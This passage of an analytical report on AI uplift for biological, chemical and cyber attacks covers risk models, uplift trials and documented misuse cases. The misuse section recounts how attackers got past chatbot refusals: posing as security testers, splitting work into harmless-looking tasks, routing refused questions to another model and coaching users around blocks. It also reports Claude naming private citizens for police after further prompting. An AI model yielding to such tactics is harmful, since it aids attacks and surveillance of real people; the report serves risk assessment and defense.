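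Such differences within a group can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose that one novice in 100 completes any step 90 percent of the time and the other 99 complete it 1 percent of the time. The average novice then completes a step about 1.9 percent of the time, and multiplying that average over three steps gives about 7 successes per million novices. The true number is about 7,300 per million, because the same talented few tend to complete every step. Defining novices by their lack of a degree can therefore hide the people most likely to succeed. Righetti warned the reviewers about this mistake and adjusted for it by judgment.

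### How firm the inputs are

The numbers of people are the best-supported inputs. Righetti started from US degree records, left out people who probably lacked money or whose skills were out of date, and scaled the result up to the world. The estimate of deaths is also reasonably well grounded in data on natural epidemics, although the average depends heavily on rare outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people. Without those outbreaks, the average in most of Righetti's sources falls from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

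Laboratory success is much less certain. In 2025 Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well beginners did at such work. As a rough check, Righetti used error rates in other skilled activities to estimate a science graduate's chance of success. The estimates ranged from near zero to 85 percent, with the highest based on the accident rate of inexperienced glider pilots. Righetti did not rely on these comparisons and gave more weight to expert judgment, though the experts also disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

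The answer also depends on how long people persist. Righetti looked at past plots, expert judgment, and how long people keep up diets and gym memberships, and estimated that about 32 percent of people who put in one month of effort would continue to three months, and about 8 percent to a year. The experts estimated that nearly two-thirds of science graduates' successes without AI come from the few who keep going for at least a year. To raise the group's overall success rate by much, an AI system would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

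To estimate the chance of getting past real-world obstacles, Righetti used comparisons that included plots to assassinate American presidents, of which 2 in 32 (6 percent) injured their target, and famous heists, of which 18 in 23 (78 percent) succeeded. Choosing between these rates is again a matter of judgment.

### How many people would try

The least certain input is the share of people who would try. Righetti defines trying as at least a month of serious effort in a given year, and settles on 0.03 per million people a year for science graduates, or about one in 33 million. The methods behind this number gave answers ranging from 0.00002 per million, based on the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, to 100 per million, from some of the surveyed forecasters. Righetti thinks the highest answers came from people who misread the question.

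One of the comparisons contains a mistake. Righetti guessed that attempts to cause an epidemic might be about as frequent, per person, as plots to assassinate an American president. The main text puts the rate of these plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. But the 32 plots took place over nearly 80 years in a country with an average of about 175 million adults, which is one plot per 400 million person-years, as an appendix correctly calculates. The figure in the main text is therefore more than 30 times too high.

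The estimate of 0.03 per million is the geometric midpoint between this mistaken figure and the 0.01 per million that Righetti got from past chemical and biological cases. With the corrected figure, the midpoint would be about 0.005, a sixth as high. The appendix ends with an even lower estimate of one person in a billion each year (one in 50 million to one in 5 billion), which is a thirtieth of the rate for science graduates in the main model.

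If everyone except the PhDs had the appendix's rate, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise with AI from about 0.12 to 0.28 percent, slightly more than doubling instead of becoming seven times as high. PhDs would become the main source of risk, supplying about 85 percent of it with AI and about three-quarters of the increase. This may exaggerate the gap between PhDs and the others, because it makes a PhD 300 times as likely to try as a science graduate without AI. If all three groups' rates were instead a thirtieth of those in the table, each group's share of the risk would match the table, but the added deaths would fall from 12,000 a year to about 400.

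The PhDs' lead without AI also depends on a guess, because Righetti assumes that they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. If the two groups were equally willing, science graduates would supply 58 percent of the baseline risk and PhDs only 22 percent. It is reasonable to expect a difference, because people who know the field are more aware of what is possible and people who expect to succeed are more likely to start. The main example is Bruce Ivins, but he may not have sent the anthrax letters, and if he did, he chose a disease that does not normally spread between people.

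Recorded cases provide a rough check on all these rates. If the rates apply to everyone in each group, including the many people who would fail, the main model implies two to three serious attempts a year worldwide to start an epidemic. In START's data, Righetti found only 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of individuals who had pursued a biological agent other than a toxin, about 0.4 a year, and not all of them necessarily wanted an epidemic. The main rates therefore look several times too high, unless the database misses most attempts, which it may well do. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use ricin, more than 30 times the rate of public incidents.

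Better AI evaluations would not settle this question. Police and intelligence agencies may have useful private records of plots they stopped, but those records cover the past, and a well-publicized AI system or a new pandemic might change how many people consider such an attack. Even 50 years without a catastrophe would not help much, since that is likely whether the annual risk is 0.15 or 1 percent.

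In Righetti's tests, the effect of willingness depends heavily on ability. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. AI would therefore be most dangerous if it made an attack both easier and more attractive to the same people.

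We cannot tell from the model whether lone actors are a greater danger than states or organized groups, because it leaves those out. Adding them would require estimating how many groups would want a contagious weapon, but the record of organized attackers mostly involves chemical weapons and toxins. An estimate for states would also have to include governments that build such a weapon for deterrence and then lose control of it, as the Soviet Union did with anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

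### Forecasts of terrorism and cyberattacks

Some forecasts describe how an attack might happen without giving its probability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends toward decentralization and lone-actor violence. This forecast covers terrorism in general, most of which uses ordinary weapons, so it is weak evidence about who would cause a catastrophe.

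*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, works backward from an imagined attack to the mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could have contributed to it. It covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur. These predictions are easier to check than a yearly probability of 1 percent, because a single attack could show some of them to be wrong. But one attack would be weak evidence about who is most likely to carry out the next.

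The chain model also applies to cyberattacks, where someone other than the attacker has often completed the hardest step. Publishing Mirai's code and the stolen tool behind WannaCry shortened the chain for everyone who could get a copy. Published code helps less with a theft like the one from Bybit, where the thieves must find a way into one particular company. An AI system that could find its own way into a company would shorten the chain much more than published code does.

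Estimating how many people would try is easier for ordinary cyberattacks. Criminals attempt ransomware attacks and thefts all the time, so companies and the police can count many of the attempts and see how the number changes as AI improves. Analysts would still have to guess how many people would attempt a cyberattack meant to cause a national disaster, because criminals who want money have little reason to attempt one.

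## Experiments on who gains most from AI assistance

Righetti had no trial results in 2025 when estimating how much AI would help people make a virus. Researchers have since run several uplift trials, in which some participants can use an AI system and others can use only the internet. The better trials assign people at random, so that the AI users are not simply the more motivated or skilled participants.

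Most participants in these experiments have been beginners working alone. The AI systems of mid-2025 helped them a great deal on written questions but little in the laboratory. Biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with AI, though the plans still contained serious mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a trial of an organized team with money, weeks to work and a division of labor.

### Early trials of attack planning

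In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND divided 36 people into cells of three and asked each cell to plan a biological attack. Some cells had a chatbot as well as the internet. All the plans had major flaws, and judges found no statistically significant difference between those made with and without a chatbot. Participants used public versions of the chatbots, which often refused to help, so the results partly reflect those refusals.

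OpenAI (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

### Novices in the laboratory

Neither trial involved laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They were asked to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had a ChatGPT model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

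Three people in the ChatGPT group succeeded on the first try, compared with one in the other group. After a second try, the totals were four and three, and a difference of one could easily be luck. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy for their purpose, since a trial cannot detect much uplift if most people succeed without AI. They also saw AI advice go wrong in preparatory sessions, where a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

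*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run with the research organization Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

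Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the ratio between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a difference somewhere between 10 percentage points in favor of the internet group and 7 points in favor of the AI group. (A ratio as high as 2.62 is plausible only if the true rate without AI was well below 6.6 percent.)

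The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these systems did not add the 10 percentage points that Righetti, one of its senior authors, had proposed as the laboratory part of a capability threshold. The trial did not test that threshold exactly, because the threshold concerns science graduates and a virus as complex as influenza. Active Site's participants also received a working laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

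The AI group did make smaller gains. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. People with AI finished this task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

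The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, while experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One main explanation for why so little of that ability carried over to the laboratory is hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

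The other explanation is that the advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and method, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

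If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who worked out the right approach despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. SecureBio had argued a month earlier that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated, so the result favors its existing position, but the notebooks are good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current systems could well find more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one.

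### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on work done entirely at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered difficult biology questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer design and coding problems for up to 13 hours.

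AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, or about 3.4 times. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is far too large to be chance, although ten people supplied most of the written answers.

The gain disappeared on one of the eight sets of tasks, where novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58. For that set, both groups had received the paper on which it was based. Much of the benefit on the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right source, which a determined attacker with more time might manage without AI.

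Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 0.28, experts scored 0.22, and novices with only the internet scored 0.05. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison does not show how much they would have gained from it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares these results with those of the Active Site trial and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The two trials used models of about the same age, so newer AI does not explain the difference.

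### Trained biologists and chemists

Most of the public evidence about trained people comes from Anthropic, which publishes its tests of each new Claude model in a system card. Few other developers had done comparable work by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited Anthropic with a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. It listed no such trials for the six other developers it assessed, though one of them, OpenAI, had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

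In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefense, had 16 hours to write a plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, and ten people with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. A control group of six with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Nobody produced a complete plan, and the best plan had two fatal mistakes.

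Ten more biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders did not think any plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. But specialists in virology and weapons defense consistently produced largely feasible scenarios with it. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. However, Anthropic also assumed that experts could find credible routes to catastrophe without AI, so the quality of their plans is weak evidence of how much the model added.

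Later exercises tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using AI and asked each pair to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

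When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, although graders could not reliably tell their work apart. With five or six teams, one unusually good pair can decide the ranking. Across the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

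The estimates of time saved are even less certain, because no team did the same work without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that an exercise with the newer Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, far below the figure for Mythos 5. The tasks differed, so the drop does not mean that the newer model is less useful. An expert team again wrote the highest-rated report, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that these exercises would reveal in advance when a model will start to make such plans work.

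There is almost no comparative evidence for chemical weapons. Anthropic relied on two experts for Mythos Preview and three for Mythos 5.1, with no control group. Two of the three rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Three ratings that far apart can't support an estimate of uplift. The gap is serious because organized groups have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones.

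| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in cells of three | Cells with only the internet | Attack plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Internet only | Questions on biological threats | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet only | Laboratory work with bacteria | 4 of 5 succeeded, against 3 of 5 |
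| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Biology at a computer | About 17% correct, against 5% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 28 biologists with doctorates | Internet only, or an older model | Written laboratory plan | 4.3 fatal mistakes, against 6.6 with the older model |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each with an AI specialist | Graders' estimate | Defense against a crop disease | 16 hours, against 40–95 working days |

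### Hackers, beginners and AI agents

Cyber trials provide less evidence. In Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), 62 employees, about half of them experts in offensive security, attacked a simulated network with and without Llama 3. With the model, novices completed about a fifth more of the attack than they did without it, and experts completed slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models.

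*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one Austrian computer science student who used AI to learn to solve security puzzles, and surveys 29 entrants in a national hacking competition. The student had about six years of practical experience with computer systems, so was not a typical beginner. Because the case study covers one person and has no comparison, it cannot show uplift.

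More of the research compares professionals with AI agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals did and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen.

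These results carry over to real attacks more directly than the biology results do. Network attackers also work at a computer, so they face no equivalent of the step from a written answer to laboratory work. But finding a weakness in a university network with the owner's permission is easier than stealing $1.5 billion from an exchange without being stopped.

### When the largest gain belongs to the wrong person

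Trials usually report relative gains, such as a ratio of success rates or odds, but the danger depends on the absolute rate of success. Suppose AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by 4.16, the figure Zhang and colleagues found for novices. An individual with a 0.1 percent chance would rise to about 0.4 percent, and a team with a 50 percent chance would rise to about 81 percent. The team would gain about 31 percentage points, compared with about a third of one point for the individual.

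The biologists' plans for recovering a virus illustrate the difference. Any one of the 18 mistakes would be fatal, so a beginner who went from ten mistakes to four would still fail, while a specialist who went from one to none would improve much less but have a plan that might work. Average scores hide this, so it is better to count the plans with no fatal mistakes, and Anthropic's trial had none.

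The kind of task also affects who gains most. Novices do well with AI on questions with one short answer, because the model often gives the right one. Making a long plan depends more on noticing the model's mistakes, which experts do better. This advantage should shrink as models make fewer mistakes, and the result with Mythos 5, where generalists did better than specialists, may be an early sign of that.

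The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' view that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. The likelihood would double if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and became five times as likely to cause an outbreak while nothing else changed, since a quarter times five, plus the other three-quarters, is two. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for example by supposing that most novices with good laboratory skills would still fail at something else.

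### No trial of an organized team

The RAND trial and Anthropic's exercises come closest to testing organized groups. RAND's three-person cells wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Anthropic's pairs worked for 16 hours. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 to five three-person teams of non-experts and asked them for catastrophic scenarios, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. These teams were the size of small cells, but they had no budget for equipment, could not hire anyone and had no chance to learn from a failed experiment. Romero-Severson and colleagues deliberately kept their participants apart because they had lone or isolated attackers in mind, and noted that studying threats from groups and institutions would require trials of groups.

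One reason for the gap is the amount of participants' time that trials take. The Active Site trial required almost 24,000 hours at full attendance and was still too small to detect a modest effect. A trial of teams yields only one result per team, so getting the same number of results from teams of ten would take more than 1,500 people.

Results for individuals are a poor guide to what a team could do. Of all 153 Active Site participants, 9 (about 6 percent) completed the core tasks. If ten such people worked independently, the chance that at least one would finish would be about 45 percent. A team working together could do better by giving each task to whoever was best at it, so even a team of beginners might have a high success rate on these simplified tasks without any AI. But Aum Shinrikyo's biological program failed partly because its leaders did not correct their mistakes. A trial might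 show whether AI advice helps a group notice such mistakes or just makes it more confident in a bad plan.

Trials of trained scientists doing laboratory work are also missing. Every published laboratory trial described here tested novices, so no trial has tested Righetti's assumption that AI would double the laboratory success of people with doctorates.

### Agents that do the work themselves

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats uplift as a change in what people can do, which fits poorly when they hand the work over to an AI system. A student who has the system do a whole assignment may learn nothing and still get a high mark. Likewise, an attacker cares only about the result.

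Several results suggest that human users already add little to AI models' work on some tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone usually beat novices using AI, and novices who deferred more to the models did better. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 0.49 and the novices with AI 0.25. In Anthropic's trial of plans for recovering a virus, five runs by Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, compared with 4.3 for biologists using the same model. Five runs are too few to show that the model did better alone, but the biologists evidently did not improve much on its work.

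Agents can also manage whole projects at a computer. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign with almost no human involvement after the initial instructions. About 35 percent of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it focused on one target at a time, and Anthropic expected better results with expert guidance. The Decoder reports that the same model solved about 30 percent of a set of biology data analysis problems that none of the chosen experts had solved.

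Physical work is harder to hand over to AI, but not impossible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot. The system can grow cells on its own about as well as a person can, and growing cells was the one Active Site task on which AI clearly helped novices. Someone would still have to buy or rent such a robot, supply it and explain to its owner what it was for. An organized group or a state could do this more easily than a lone actor, and an insider might already have access to one.

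Delegating work to AI agents shortens Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, because an agent can complete a step about as well for a weak actor as for a strong one. The remaining steps, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, then matter more. Lone actors would gain most in relative terms, because one person could have something like the division of labor that only organizations have now. But a larger group could run more agents, check the agents' work against each other and pay for longer attempts.

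A trial that measures how well a novice learns would miss most of this. Researchers would also need a group of participants who hand over as much as possible to the agent and do only what it cannot, as well as runs with no person involved. Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview included runs without a person, but only for a written plan. In a laboratory, the novice would do the physical work, and the trial would measure how well someone can follow instructions from a system that sees the results and corrects the next step. The Active Site participants could have used AI in roughly this way, but two in five never showed it a picture.

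## Who has been caught misusing AI

Trials can measure how much an AI system helps volunteers, but they can't show who uses one to attack people. The companies that run these systems have better evidence on that because they can investigate suspicious accounts and publish what they find. Most of the rest comes from police, courts and researchers who interview former fighters.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The users include governments, weapons engineers, criminals and a political activist. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so the number of each type is weak evidence of how common that type is. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model families.

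### Governments and their contractors

Anthropic disclosed the first large case in November 2025. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators pretended to be security testers and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its output.

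In the 2026 report, Anthropic's evidence on a Russian operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least two makers of drone parts, the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When security products began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

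Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government networks long before it had AI agents, so the agents mainly saved it time and labor. That could still have a large effect on defenders, because attackers used to have to spend time and money replacing a tool each time defenders learned to recognize it, and now an agent can replace it.

Governments also used Claude to watch their own citizens. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used it to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Chinese security bodies used it to write daily reports on dissidents. In one case Claude first refused a request, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the police to target. Anthropic could not see what happened to people identified this way. In these cases AI did work that governments could have hired programmers and analysts to do, though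 Mali might have struggled to find them.

Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could help someone make a weapon. At least four had links to state institutions or state-funded programs. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, a platform gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude, and its developers routed questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments, but Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour.

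All five cases involved working scientists, whereas most uplift trials have tested novices. The cases don't rule out attempts by novices, though. Anthropic's filters are meant to block novices who ask about known weapons, and a blocked novice would make a less notable case. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search was very unlikely to find lone amateurs.

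Even the users may not know what their research is for. Most scientists at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

### Insurgents and criminal groups

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programs, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers. The users had one copy of Claude write guidance software, another do research and a third review the code. Claude blocked many of their requests, but they hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions.

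The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen and already has ballistic missiles, but Anthropic attributes the work only to a cell. A few independent plotters would be unlikely to run three missile programs at once, so the cell probably belonged to a larger organization.

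The fullest evidence on insurgents comes from former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist movement in northeastern Nigeria that has split into rival factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed them in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she writes that they had begun using AI years earlier.

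HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study based on 57 interviews with 27 people. The interviewees said that both main factions had specialist AI units, which put commanders' questions to the chatbots and passed the answers back. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, provided laptops and helped when a chatbot refused to answer. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves.

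The former members said that chatbots had helped them identify captured weapons, make bombs more powerful and plan attacks with fewer fighters. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them told Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The advice was not always good. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

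Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities and does not claim that AI made any attack possible. The foreign trainers belonged to networks that also pass on weapons skills and battlefield tactics, so some of the improvement may have come from people rather than AI. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, but they described training that continued into 2025, so either some of their accounts were secondhand or one of the dates is wrong. Either way, they were mostly describing AI systems much weaker than today's.

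The study is more useful as evidence about safeguards. A lone user must work around a refusal without help, but Boko Haram's units had coaches, paid subscriptions and spare accounts. This fits the assumption that refusals stop individuals more often than organized groups, at least with the safeguards of that period. Some former members said the group had considered weapons that could cause mass casualties, but its known use of AI was for ordinary weapons and tactics.

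Criminal groups have committed the largest documented thefts. Anthropic closed accounts that it linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Its affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and broke into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. In another theft, they took login data for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Some affiliates also stole victims' access to AI services and used it for further attacks at the victims' expense.

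A Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It failed to reach the model but stole working access to several AI services from one company.

Anthropic concludes that none of these operations depended on a technique new to defenders. AI made the familiar steps faster and cheaper, so one crew could handle many more victims. People directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions, so severity did not depend on automation.

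### Lone hackers and attack plotters

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic found that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organizations within a month and extort them. *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), a summary of press coverage on brainai-pro.pages.dev, reports that the victims included healthcare, emergency and government bodies and that some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. How much the victims paid is unknown.

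One individual in the 2026 report, a French-speaking activist, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks that spring. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took the records of party members and donors, as well as about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist built a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows of older stolen data. Anyone who found the site could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement. The activist used only stolen AI access throughout the month-long campaign.

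This probably would have taken a team before. But Anthropic does not say how skilled the activist already was, and its judgment that AI closed the gap with professional groups is not based on the kind of comparison a trial provides.

Ryuki Hayashi, who had no background in computing, is a clearer example of a novice. In October 2024 a Tokyo court convicted Hayashi of using chatbots to make malicious software. Hayashi had hoped to make money from ransomware, but investigators found no damage. Besides a working program, an extortion scheme needs a way into a victim's network and a way to collect the money, and today's agents can do more of those steps.

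Violent plots have produced less evidence of uplift. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also analyzes twelve violent plots in detail. The report opens with the case of a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning, but few details are public.

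Two US attacks show why an attacker's use of a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot made a difference. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel after shooting himself, causing minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, but he was also a serving special forces soldier. That May, Guy Bartkus died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and injured four others. Prosecutors said Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and that another man, Daniel Park, had supplied chemicals for the bomb. Although Bartkus looked like a lone attacker, he may have belonged to a small cell.

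A plotter in 2025 might ask a chatbot the questions that a plotter in 2015 would have typed into a search engine. Juelich reports that all four leading chatbots that GAO tested produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. This shows that help was available, but not that it would have made anyone more likely to succeed than they would have been using the internet alone.

| Attacker | Type | What AI did | Known result |
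|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese group, 2025 | State | 80–90% of the work against about 30 targets | Entry to a few of them |
| Russian operation, 2026 | State | Ran phishing and rewrote malicious software | Theft of official email and drone designs |
| Mali consultant | Probably a state contractor | Wrote surveillance software | A working platform, effects unknown |
| Yemeni cell | Probably an organized group | Wrote guidance software | A rocket test, apparently failed |
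| Boko Haram | Insurgents | Advised on bombs, weapons and tactics | Gains reported but not measured |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal group | Nearly all the work in some thefts | Theft of millions of payment card records |
| Extortionist, 2025 | Individual | Helped with theft and extortion | 17 victims |
| French-speaking activist | Individual | Wrote tools and managed agents | Entry to at least 14 targets |
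| Las Vegas bomber | Individual | Answered questions about explosives | 7 minor injuries |
| Palm Springs bomber | Individual or cell of two | Answered questions about explosives | 4 injured |

In most of these cyber cases, AI let the same attackers make many more attempts, an effect the formula for added risk leaves out. Analysts should therefore count attempts per attacker as well as the number of attackers, especially for crimes a person can repeat every day.

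### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Officials expected AI to increase cyberattacks before they had seen an increase. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months, though Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws.

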